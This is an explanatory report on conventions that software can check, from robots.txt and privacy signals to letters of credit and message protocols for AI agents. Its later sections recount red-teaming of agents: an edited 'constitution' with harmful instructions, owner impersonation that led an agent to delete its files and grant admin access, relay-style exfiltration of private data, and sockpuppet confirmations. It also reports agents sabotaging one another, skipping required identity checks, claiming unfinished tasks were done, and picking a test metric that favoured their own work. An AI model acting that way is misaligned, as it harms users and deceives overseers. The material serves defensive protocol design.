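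Estimates of how often AI bots ignore robots.txt vary with who counts and how. The company TollBit publishes regular figures, and its *State of the AI Bots*, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* report them for different periods.

| Period | What TollBit counted | Share that reached disallowed pages |
|---|---|---|
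| April–June 2025 | Requests by all AI bots | 13.26% |
| October–December 2025 | Page scrapes by all AI bots | 30% |
| October–December 2025 | Page scrapes by ChatGPT-User | 42% |
| January–June 2026 | AI page fetchers, on European sites | about 15% |

The ChatGPT-User bot fetches a page when someone's question to ChatGPT requires it. The table does not show a trend, because the measure and the set of sites changed. WIRED also reported about 13% for the last quarter of 2025, which conflicts with Digiday's 30%.

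TollBit sells content licensing and a paywall that charges bots for access, so it benefits when publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. It counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey. Its counts could also be too low, because a bot disguised as a browser may not be counted. PPC Land (2026) also points out that a bot cannot break a rule addressed to it if no robots.txt file names it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, for example, so a low number of bypasses would be weak evidence about its behaviour.

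University researchers have less to gain from a high figure. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues ran their own web server and found that ChatGPT-User fetched pages their robots.txt file disallowed, although OpenAI's documentation at the time said the bot would comply. Chen and colleagues later found that Anthropic's fetcher had requested the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no requests for the file from OpenAI's fetcher and could attribute none to xAI's. These two services did not read the file, but they broke no ban, because the test sites allowed every bot to fetch every page.

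In December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt. It now says in its documentation that the rules may not apply, because a person asked for the page. Google and Perplexity say much the same about their own user-triggered bots, while Anthropic says that all of its bots respect the file. The written standard defines rules for crawlers and doesn't cover fetches that a user triggers. Parties who would all get the same result from applying a rule can therefore still disagree about whether it applies.

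Some site owners now block bots instead of asking them to stay away. In *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, Fox (2026) explains that most user-triggered bots ignore robots.txt but that a site can refuse their requests at the server. Fox urges owners to consider all the consequences before doing so. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked AI training crawlers and user-triggered agents from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, and it can withdraw a bot's trusted status across all of them, which would harm the bot far more than annoying one site owner would.

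Blocking crawlers can also hurt the site. News publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton that PPC Land describes. Some crawlers collect pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks them to avoid training may also lose its place in search results.

In October 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to honour a shared opt-out from AI training. A site owner adds a group to robots.txt under the name `__usage_ai-training` and lists the pages it covers. The group is a request about what companies do with pages after fetching them. No bot uses that name, and the group doesn't prevent any bot from fetching a page, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

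The companies will adopt the opt-out token at different times. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, Microsoft will drop its older opt-out signals on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them must switch by then. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that nothing enforces the companies' promise.

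Training is harder for a publisher to check than a fetch, because it leaves no entry in the site's log. Cui and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by testing whether models could reproduce sentences from restricted sites. Closed models had memorised 382 of 2,622 sentences. But a company may have got the text from an intermediary such as Common Crawl, whose collections of web pages many developers use for training. The researchers found 5,880 cases in which a site gave conflicting instructions to an AI company's bot and to Common Crawl's.

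### One bit, with and without a law

From 2011, major browsers let people turn on Do Not Track, which added "DNT: 1" to every page request to ask sites not to track them. Like the evil bit, it worked only if the party with a reason to cheat cooperated. Advertisers earned money from tracking, and users had no practical way to see what a company did with their data once it reached the company's servers.

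Companies could also disagree about what they had promised, because the standards group never agreed on what "tracking" meant. Some advertising groups were willing to honour the signal while few people used it, on the understanding that it expressed a deliberate choice. In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Roy Fielding, an editor of the proposed standard, responded with a change that made the Apache web server ignore the signal from that browser. Yahoo announced that it would ignore it too.

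The objection had some logic, because if a browser sends 1 for everyone, a site can't tell users who object to tracking from users who never opened the settings menu. But advertisers also had a financial reason to accept it, since the change threatened to make the promise expensive to keep. Some people who left the setting alone presumably did not want companies to track them.

Microsoft stopped turning on Do Not Track by default in 2015, but few sites honored the signal by then. The group developing the standard closed in 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because sites could use it to help tell browsers apart, which made it slightly useful for tracking.

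Global Privacy Control, introduced in 2020, is almost the same message, sent by the browser as "Sec-GPC: 1", but California's privacy regulations give it legal effect. A business covered by the law must treat it as a request not to sell or share that person's data. The law defines "sell" and "share", so a site can't use its own definitions.

Colorado also requires businesses to honour the signal, and its rules address the problem that hurt Do Not Track. A browser that comes with a device may not switch on the signal by default, but deliberately installing a privacy tool counts as a choice to send it, even if the tool does so from the start. California will go further from January 2027 by requiring browsers to offer users a setting that sends the signal.

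In 2022 California's attorney general announced a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, whose site had allegedly ignored the signal. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included ignoring such signals. The same year, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint search for other violators.

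An investigator can easily do a first check by visiting a site with the signal on and watching whether the browser still sends data to advertisers. This check can't detect a later sale between two companies' servers.

Compliance remains patchy. Researchers at Wesleyan University, including Sebastian Zimmeck, who helped create Global Privacy Control, repeatedly checked thousands of sites in 2023 and 2024 for the codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Fewer than half of the sites with such codes registered the opt-out in all of them. The codes alone don't prove whether a company sold data illegally or kept its promise.

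A law has not been enough, partly because the expected fine can be much smaller than what a site earns by ignoring the bit. Suppose a site earns $500,000 a year from the data of visitors who have opted out, and has a 1% chance each year of being fined $1.2 million. Its expected fine is $12,000 a year. The law gives the bit a meaning that a court can apply, but the site still profits by ignoring it unless regulators check often or impose much larger penalties.

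### Paying against documents

A letter of credit backs the rule with money from the start. Suppose a factory in Vietnam wants to be sure of payment before it ships brackets to a buyer in Germany, who doesn't want to pay until they ship. The buyer's bank therefore promises to pay if the factory presents specified documents by a set date. These usually include an invoice and a bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods), and may include an inspector's certificate.

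Most letters of credit follow the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, whose current version, UCP 600, took effect in 2007. Under these rules, banks deal with documents, not goods. A bank has at most five banking days to decide whether the documents comply "on their face". If they do, it pays, even if the buyer has complained about the goods.

The rules also leave little room for persuasion. If the factory adds a glowing letter that the credit does not require, the bank disregards it. The bank also disregards any condition in the credit that no document can show, such as "the brackets must be strong." The credit can instead require an inspector's certificate showing that the brackets passed the strength test. If the bank refuses payment, it has to list every defect in a single notice and can't raise others later.

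Courts have applied such conditions strictly. In a 1942 British case, a credit called for documents covering "Coromandel groundnuts", but the bill of lading described "machine-shelled groundnut kernels". Although traders knew these were the same thing, the Court of Appeal held that Hambros Bank could refuse payment because a banker could not be expected to know the vocabulary of every trade. UCP 600 is somewhat looser and does not require every document to use identical words, as long as the documents don't conflict.

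Strictness led to many rejections. According to the introduction to UCP 600, surveys had found that banks rejected about 70% of presentations the first time. Exporters need not be unusually careless for this to happen, because a single wrong document makes the whole presentation fail. If a presentation contains ten documents and each has an independent 11% chance of a defect, it has a 69% chance of failing. An honest sender can therefore satisfy a convention that requires one correct message much more easily than one that requires ten.

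Most rejections don't end the deal, because the buyer can waive the defects. In research published in 2000, the legal scholar Ronald Mann examined 500 transactions and found defects in 73% of the presentations. Buyers waived them in almost every case, and the sellers were paid. A strict rule can therefore work tolerably well when the parties want to go on trading. But if the buyer wants to get out, and the price of brackets falls from $100,000 to $80,000 while the ship is at sea, a misspelled company name lets the buyer escape the contract and save $20,000.

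Judging by paper alone can lead to payment on forged or false documents, as well as to wrongful rejection. If a bank pays in good faith on documents that appear to comply, the buyer must reimburse it even if the documents turn out to be false. The buyer then bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the seller, who may have disappeared.

The leading British case on strict compliance began in the 1920s, when Dawson Partners, a buyer of vanilla beans from what is now Indonesia, told its bank to pay on a certificate of quality signed by "experts". The banks used a telegraph code that did not distinguish singular from plural, and the bank abroad paid on the certificate of one expert. The seller had shipped mostly rubbish. In 1927 the House of Lords held that the bank could not recover the money from Dawson. Lord Sumner wrote that there was no room for documents "which are almost the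 same, or which will do just as well". If two experts had signed equally worthless certificates, Dawson would have borne the loss.

Courts recognise an exception for fraud. In a 1941 New York case, a buyer who had ordered bristles alleged that the seller had filled the crates with cow hair and rubbish. The court allowed the buyer to seek an order stopping payment because the bank had learned of the alleged fraud before it paid. The exception has to be narrow, because if an accusation alone could stop payment, any buyer who regretted a purchase could make one, and the bank would again have to judge which side argued better.

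In 1982 the House of Lords read the fraud exception for letters of credit narrowly. A credit required shipment by 15 December, but the goods were loaded on the 16th. An employee of the loading brokers put the 15th on the bill of lading without the seller's knowledge, so the bill was false but met the credit's written terms. The Lords held that the bank could not rely on the fraud exception to refuse payment, because the seller itself had not been dishonest.

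## Making a message checkable by a program

A program would have accepted the backdated bill of lading too, because only evidence from outside the document could have shown that the date was false.

An agent that receives PASS faces the same limit, but software can check a lot before that point. The buyer's agent can run five checks on each message in order, stopping at the first failure.

| Check | What software can settle | What it leaves open |
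|---|---|---|
| Does the message parse? | Whether it has the required fields, with permitted values | Whether both sides mean the same thing by those values |
| Who sent it? | Whether the holder of a particular key signed it | Who controls the key, and whether they deserve trust |
| Is it fresh? | Whether it is recent and has not arrived before | Whether the facts in it are still current |
| Was the sender authorised? | Whether a signed grant of authority covers it | Whether anyone should have made that grant |
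| Is the claim true? | Claims about data that the receiver holds | Claims about anything else, including brackets |

The first four checks usually take a computer a fraction of a second. The fifth may require breaking brackets in a lab, so it makes sense to run it last.

### Formats that a program can read

Parsing a message means splitting it into named parts that a program can use. When a message contains PASS and a batch number, the program checks that the word is one of the two allowed and that the batch is on the order.

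*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes an exchange that applies this check to negotiations between personal agents. Every message has a type, such as a call for proposals, an offer or a rejection, and each type has a schema that lists the fields a message must contain. A gateway checks the sender's login token and compares the message with its schema before delivering it. In a 12-hour run with 12 agents, the exchange carried 9,672 offers with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds.

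The agents were Python scripts, not language models, and no negotiation ended in acceptance in the short runs under the strictest policy. The experiment therefore shows that the exchange can keep up with the traffic, but not that language models would fill in the fields correctly or honestly.

*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models cooperated better with typed messages than with free text. In one task, five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot that suited all of them. In the free-text version, the agents shared a running record of proposed and rejected slots but otherwise wrote what they liked. In the typed version, they first named broad periods, such as the morning of day 1, and then proposed exact slots. Finally, each agent sent a 1 or a 0 for every slot on a numbered list.

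In one failed free-text negotiation, four agents had said yes to a slot that suited everyone, and the fifth replied only "Day 4 08:00-08:20". The agent keeping the tally did not count that as a yes, so the slot stayed pending until the rounds ran out. With typed votes, the group agreed on the same slot in the third round.

Two other tasks, a reasoning task and a game, compared free text with a typed format. In the reasoning task, two agents each held part of the evidence needed to answer a question, and they had to tag each line as a question, a reply or a final answer. In the game, four to eight agents collected resources on a map, and each agent could see only part of it. The table shows how each format changed scores (on a scale from 0 to 100) and the number of tokens in the messages. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

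| Task | Change in score, by model | Change in message tokens, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 to 7.4 points higher | 45% to 73% fewer |
| Scheduling | 23.5 to 40 points higher | From 48% fewer to 67% more |
| Game | 1.1 to 2.3 points higher | 20% to 46% fewer |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. In scheduling, the whole procedure changed along with the vocabulary, and in the reasoning task the typed version also told agents to ask for missing evidence. The agents also shared a goal, so none had a reason to lie.

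Each message in the game had a software-written line about the sender's position and load, a line with an observation, and one free sentence from the model. The software rejected coordinates that the sender had no evidence for, invented quantities, and unsupported claims about how much a warehouse could hold. Chu and colleagues did not measure the effect of these checks separately from that of the rest of the format. The checks were possible because the software had access to what each agent had observed. A buyer's software doesn't have that kind of access to a supplier's lab.

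### From beliefs to commitments

Two companies can agree to use the word PASS but mean different things by it. Designers of agent languages faced this problem in the 1990s. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known languages. KQML, from the early 1990s, labelled each message with a "performative", a verb such as *ask* or *tell* for what the sender was doing. Its successor, FIPA-ACL, gave each message formal fields for sender, receiver and content. It drew on speech-act theory, which treats utterances such as promises as actions.

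FIPA defined its verbs by the sender's state of mind. An agent could properly *inform* another agent of a fact only if it believed the fact, intended the other agent to believe it, and did not think the other agent already knew whether it was true.

Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages* (1998) that nobody can check whether a sender meets a definition based on the sender's beliefs. The receiver sees only the messages, and even someone with the sender's code may be unable to tell which parts count as beliefs. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment has a debtor, a creditor and something the debtor must bring about, so an observer with a record of messages and events can check whether the debtor has kept it.

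This objection is stronger for language models, which sometimes report tool results that never occurred. If PASS meant that the supplier's agent believed the batch had passed, the two companies would have to argue after a false PASS about what a language model believed. Suppose PASS instead commits the supplier to produce a test record on request or refund the payment. The claim could still be false, but an arbitrator could then decide who owes what using only the message, the request and whatever the supplier produced.

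Some messages are harder to convert into a form that a program can check. If a buyer asks an agent for its best guess about next month's steel price, its answer is a report of what it believes. A rule that made the agent's owner pay for every wrong guess would mostly lead agents to stop guessing.

Both sides also need the same version of the definition. In Agora, which Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed in 2024, agents write protocol documents that describe a message format and how to use it. They refer to each document by its hash, a short string that a program computes from the text, so two versions that differ by a single comma have different hashes. Agents in Agora can use code for frequent exchanges and keep ordinary language for rare ones.

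Two agents that quote the same hash have the same text, though they may still interpret it differently. Sander and colleagues describe a trade-off that Marro's team identified: no protocol can be fully versatile, efficient and easy for any agent to adopt at the same time. A two-word vocabulary is efficient and easy to adopt, but not versatile.

An agent that stores only a link to its rules has no protection against changes to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat access. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher then edited the document to add harmful instructions, such as getting other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher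 kept rewording the instructions until Ash complied with all of them. If Ash's software had stored a hash of the original and refused any text that didn't match, it would have rejected the document after the first edit.

### One free-text field

A schema can't keep out persuasion if one of its fields accepts free text. An offer in LLM-X contains a value, a time and conditions. If the conditions can be any string, a supplier can put its whole sales pitch there, and the gateway will deliver it as a valid offer. Lorenzoni and colleagues count schema validation among their protections against prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as instructions. Validation protects against this only to the extent that the schema restricts what each field can contain.

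Even a short free-text field lets a message carry much more information. A PASS or FAIL result carries one bit, while a note of 200 characters drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can carry up to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits, which is enough to include the compliments and mention the waiting truck.

A supplier may be able to put persuasive text even in fields meant for names or reference codes. If it can choose its agent's name, it can register the agent as "Buyer-Approved Quality Audit". If it can choose its reference codes, it can write words in them. The buyer can prevent this by issuing the names and codes itself, or by replacing them with numbers before any model reads the message.

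Some defences convert all outside text in this way. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. One model reads the untrusted text but can pass on only restricted values, such as a number, a true-or-false answer or a choice from a fixed list. A second model, which can take actions, sees only those values. Instructions hidden in the text can't reach the second model, because none of the permitted values can express them.

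The first model can still make mistakes. If it has to read a supplier's pitch to answer whether the batch passed, the pitch may sway it, as irrelevant friendly talk swayed the models in Buyl and colleagues' experiment. The second model will then act on a well-formed but wrong answer. The restriction limits the damage, since a successful pitch can change a "false" to a "true" but can't make the agent send money to a new bank account. A buyer is better protected if the supplier's agent has to send the fixed value itself, because then no model has to read a pitch.

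A free-text note can still be useful, for example to warn that the steel is brittle in the cold. The program can store such notes for a person to read without passing them to the model that decides on payment.

### Who sent it

A digital signature covers the exact text of a message, so the receiver's check fails if even one character has changed.

In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes a card with its name, web address and skills, and its operator can sign the card. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the agent has the skills, so Mittal's objection to unverified listings applies to signed cards too. It also doesn't prove that the key belongs to the company named on the card, so the receiver has to get the key from a source it trusts, as a site does with Web Bot Auth. The signature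 covers only the card, so the agent's later messages need a separate check.

Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, built a fuller system for agents from different organisations. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name it issues to itself. The matching public key is on a shared ledger, a record that every organisation can read and outsiders can't alter. The agent also holds verifiable credentials, statements about it that a third party has signed, such as a description of its role. When two agents meet, each must prove that it holds the secret key behind its identifier and present its credentials.

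Ordinary software did the signing and verifying, because a language model can't do the cryptography itself. But the researchers let a model run the procedure, passing each credential from one tool to the next and deciding what to do at each step. They tested several OpenAI models, with 100 runs per model inside each of two organisations and 10 runs per model between them. The results varied widely. GPT-4.1 succeeded nearly every time in one organisation and between the two, but had a low success rate in the other, even though its instructions there were largely the same.

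In several runs, a model left a required field out of a credential or misspelled an entry, so the signature no longer matched. Other agents asked again for data they already had, or waited indefinitely after both sides had proved their identity. These failures were inconvenient but not dangerous, because the software rejects an altered credential.

In a more serious failure, one agent did not prove its identity, and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough. They then issued a credential, although their instructions required both checks. This happened once in hundreds of runs, when nobody was attacking the system. But if agents skipped a check once in every 1,000 attempts, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

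Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on their implementation. They plan to have fixed code handle the credentials, while the model decides when to start a conversation and which credentials to share. This should also save time, since looking up identifiers and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time.

Agents can also fail to use an identifier they already have. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the researcher administrative access.

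Another researcher later used the same trick to make Ash send a defamatory message about a person to its entire mailing list. Shapira and colleagues were trying to find weaknesses, not to measure how often they occur, and their setup didn't follow the security advice for the software they used. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. A few lines of code comparing the user number with the owner's would have stopped the attack in either channel.

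Even a perfect check on a secret fails if someone steals the secret. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) describes a forum for AI agents that, according to the security firm Wiz, exposed about 1.5 million login tokens. Anyone with an agent's token could have posted as that agent, and the forum would have treated the posts as genuine. The forum has since fixed the flaw. The exposed data also showed that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's 1.5 million agent accounts, or roughly 88 each, so many agreeing accounts might represent very few people.

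A signature is useless to a receiver that doesn't check it. In an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, agents using short codewords began to sign them, but some receivers didn't check the signatures.

### Whether it is fresh

An impostor who can't forge a signed PASS message may still be able to resend last week's. That copy could release payment for any batch unless the signed text includes the batch number, in which case it can at most trigger a second payment for the same batch.

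The usual remedy is for the sender to include the time and a unique message number in the text it signs. The receiver then rejects any message that is too old or repeats a number it has seen before. If it accepts messages stamped up to five minutes before or after its own clock time, it has to remember each number for ten minutes, because a message stamped five minutes ahead stays acceptable for that long. Alternatively, the buyer's agent can send a random number with each request and accept only a reply that contains it. The clocks then don't need to match, but every PASS requires a request first.

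An honest sender's offer can also arrive twice, because LLM-X resends a message if no acknowledgement comes back, even when the acknowledgement was only lost. A buyer's agent should therefore pay once per batch, not once per PASS.

A program can check how old a message is, but not whether the facts in it still hold. In one of Chu and colleagues' games, a teammate had told an agent carrying sand that a warehouse had room for it. When the agent arrived, its own display showed no room for sand. The agent blamed "a sync lag", trusted the teammate's earlier report and tried to unload anyway, which failed. Chu and colleagues conclude that messages should reflect how recent their information is. PASS likewise needs the dates of both the strength test and the message, and the companies have to decide in advance how old a test can be.

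### Whether the sender had authority

Even if a message really came from the supplier's agent, the agent may not have had the authority to send it. A sales agent, for example, may hold a valid company credential but have no authority to certify test results. If the credential lists the types of message its holder may send, a program can check the message against the list.

A program can also work out an agent's authority after several delegations, because nobody can delegate more than they have. A director who can approve payments of up to $100,000 might give an agent a limit of $50,000, and that agent might give a second agent a limit of $80,000. The second agent's limit is still $50,000, the lowest in the chain. The program also has to check that each grant has a valid signature and that nobody has withdrawn it.

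Nothing written in a message should be able to add to its authority. Another researcher in *Agents of Chaos* sent an agent fake configuration commands and official-looking tags meant to switch off its restrictions. The agent refused more than 14 variations, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". This was the right answer, but it depended on the model's judgment, and the constitution trick shows that rewording can change a model's judgment. If code determines authority without using the message's text, rewording the message can't change the result.

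Authority is harder to trace when agents pass on each other's requests. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for different people. In one test, an agent received a single message, framed as a relay game, with instructions to send back its user's private wallet data and forward the same instructions to another agent. All six agents in the test group did so.

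In another, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about that agent's setup. The first agent turned this into a friendly questionnaire in its own words. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed details such as its user's medical schedule and emergency contact, and the first agent passed them to the attacker.

Each of these messages came from its apparent sender, so a signature check would have accepted them all. A program could have stopped the disclosure by enforcing a list of who may receive medical details. But a person has to write that list, and a program can't check whether the person chose wisely.

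### Whether the claim is true

A program can settle a claim completely if it has the data the claim is about. For example, it can redo a calculation or rerun the tests on a piece of code. In the scheduling task, Chu and colleagues' program could compare each agreed slot with all five calendars because the researchers had them all, while each agent had only its own.

A message that reports a check is not evidence that the check took place. In the scheduling task's typed format, every set of votes had to include the entry "math_verified": true, to confirm that the agent had done the arithmetic. The instructions told every agent to write "true", so the entry didn't show whether the agent had done it. Of the 40 failed negotiations that Chu and colleagues examined across the formats, 15 failed mainly because agents misjudged the proposed slots.

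Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A program could have caught these by inspecting the computer instead of relying on the report. With a batch of brackets, a program can inspect only more messages. It can confirm that an independent lab signed the result and that the result names the right batch, but the lab's certificate has to pass the same five checks. The checking ends only when it reaches a party the buyer already trusts or a test the buyer does itself.

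Attackers can target this chain. In one Microsoft Research test, the attacker got an agent with a good reputation to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. One agent that called the discussion a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, so the agent that posted the warning took the risk. Signatures would not have helped, because that agent did write the warning.

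The attacker can also control the accounts that an agent would use to check a message. In another test, three of the attacker's accounts, with official-sounding names, contacted agents about an audit that did not exist. Each account named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One sent the attacker a list of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, along with summaries of the conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some agents refused, and one of them pointed out that several accounts agreeing with each other is not a credential.

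The three confirmations would have been strong evidence if they had been independent. If each of three unconnected agents had a 10% chance of confirming a false claim, all three would do so only once in 1,000 cases. When one attacker controls all three, they confirm it every time, and the victims could not tell these situations apart by counting replies.

Two agents in *Agents of Chaos* made a similar mistake but reached the right answer. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents rejected the email and asked the person using the Discord account to confirm that the account was genuine. That person did, but an impostor would have given the same reply.

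A written acceptance rule can prevent this by naming the source of confirmation before any message arrives. If the rule names one lab and gives its public key, the buyer's agent can ignore everyone else who vouches for the brackets, however many there are. The obvious attacks are then to bribe the lab or steal its secret key.

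## Getting agents to keep to a written convention

A rule that names one lab protects the buyer only if the buyer's agent still follows it when a supplier offers a different confirmation. The two companies also have to agree on the lab, and both agents have to keep using PASS as the written page defines it. Researchers have studied parts of this, mostly with AI agents that started without a written rule.

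### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In the experiment where Anthropic saw agents sabotage one another, three copies of the same model each had to translate one shared program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with each other's work. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce (all agreed on a way to stop) and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or no settlement.

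The 98% slightly overstates how well the agents did, because in some of those runs one agent took control by force and only later gave it back. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action sooner.

In the better runs, the agents realized that their instructions conflicted. They left written apologies, undid the damage and asked a person to step in. That seems the right outcome, because only the people who gave the instructions could decide which language they wanted.

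Agents don't always find a rule when they need one. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A one-line rule about how often to submit requests would probably have helped them all. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on such protocols, but expects the result to depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

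### Choosing the test

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to test the performance of each version of the program and keep the best one. The agent programming in Rust proposed "an objective, verifiable criterion" after reasoning that Rust would probably win. It then looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the program.

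The losing agents kept to an agreed rule even though it meant abandoning their own tasks, which is encouraging. But all three were copies of one model, and agents from rival companies may find it harder to agree.

The agreement also led the agents to contest the choice of test instead of the program. If there are five reasonable-looking tests with independent results, and each of the three versions has a one-in-three chance of winning each test, then a given version has an 87% chance of winning at least one (1 − (2/3)⁵). An agent that knows the results and may choose the test can therefore usually choose one that its version wins. An arbitrator who checks only whether the agents ran the test correctly won't detect this.

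A supplier could do the same with brackets. If the brackets hold a steady weight but crack under vibration, the supplier's agent will propose a steady-weight test, and every PASS will be true.

Agreeing on the test before anyone knows the results would make this harder. Drawing one of the five tests at random would also help, because it returns each version's chance to one in three, but the agents would then have a reason to argue about which tests go on the list.

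A fixed rule doesn't automatically save effort either. In the contest model of persuasion, two equally effective agents each spend a quarter of the prize. If they fight over 500 orders worth $100 each, each agent spends $25 an order, or $12,500 in total, and each would spend the same amount fighting once over a rule that decides all 500. A fixed rule saves effort only if less is at stake in choosing it, for instance because every rule that both sides would consider gives similar results for most batches. Writing the rule in advance also gives people time to take part.

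The people who instructed the Mythos 5 agents had no part in choosing the test. Two of them lost the version they had asked for, under a procedure their agents had invented. A company that doesn't want this has to state whether its agent may bind it to a test's result, just as it would limit how much the agent may spend.

### How usage forms and shifts

Agents can also arrive at a shared code without anyone proposing it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of 24 agents, all built on the same model. Software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a group.

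Groups built on three of the four models agreed on a single letter within 15 rounds. Groups built on Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. When the only choices were Q and M, single agents with no history showed no significant preference, but groups tended to settle on M, so a company that tested one new agent would have missed the bias. With Llama 3.1, the bias appeared once agents had a mixed history. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time.

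To test how firmly the conventions held, Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement and then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. It ranged from 67% for Llama 2 to 2% for Llama 3, where one such agent in a group of 48 was enough. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added. Human groups in a similar experiment had needed about 25%.

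The points alone do not explain this range. If a share *m* of the group uses the new letter, an agent that adopts it averages 100*m* − 50(1 − *m*) points, and an agent that keeps the old one averages 100(1 − *m*) − 50*m*. The new letter scores higher only when *m* is above one half. An agent that knew *m* would therefore keep the old letter as long as only a minority used the new one, whichever letter came first.

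*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that results like these follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter sets. The payoffs may explain why the groups agreed at all, but not why one letter was harder to dislodge, since both letters earned the same points. The objection is stronger for trade. The paper gives the example of a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" but also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, where neither aim is scored. The agent's instructions and training determine which aim prevails, so a game with points is a poor guide to the conventions such agents would form.

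Other critics argued that the results could not be distinguished from data leakage, because the models might have been reproducing material from their training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the groups' biases and tipping points in response. The dispute hardly matters to a buyer, since an agent that gives in to one stubborn partner causes the same trouble however it learned to do so. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be quicker or slower to give in.

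### What a written text can add

Suppose some suppliers start sending PASS for batches they expect to pass but haven't tested. A buyer's agent that learns the meaning of PASS from its last five deals may adopt the new usage without anyone deciding that it should. An agent that reads the written definition before each decision can see that these suppliers are breaking the rule, however many of them there are. This is a prediction. Ashery and colleagues gave their agents no written definition, so they did not test whether agents would keep to one when a minority did not.

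Writing a convention down also can't remove the incentive to misuse it. The agents in the letter game all gained by matching, and their conventions still shifted. Suppliers also gain from overstating strength. In Crawford and Sobel's model, that incentive was enough to change what HIGH conveyed, even though its written definition stayed the same.

Writing the rule down should at least make it easier to learn. According to *Reading the Room* (2026), models find it especially hard to learn arbitrary rules by watching others, partly because a punishment often doesn't reveal which rule the offender broke. An agent that is given the rule can follow it as an instruction instead of having to infer it. For the same reason, a buyer's agent that rejects a message should name the rule the message broke.

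*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trade-off between explicit rules, which are precise but rigid, and unwritten norms, which cover more situations and adapt as agents enforce them. No list of rules for selling steel will mention every defect, but a norm such as "don't hide what the buyer would want to know" covers brittleness. But it is much harder to judge whether a seller has followed that norm than whether it has followed a rule.

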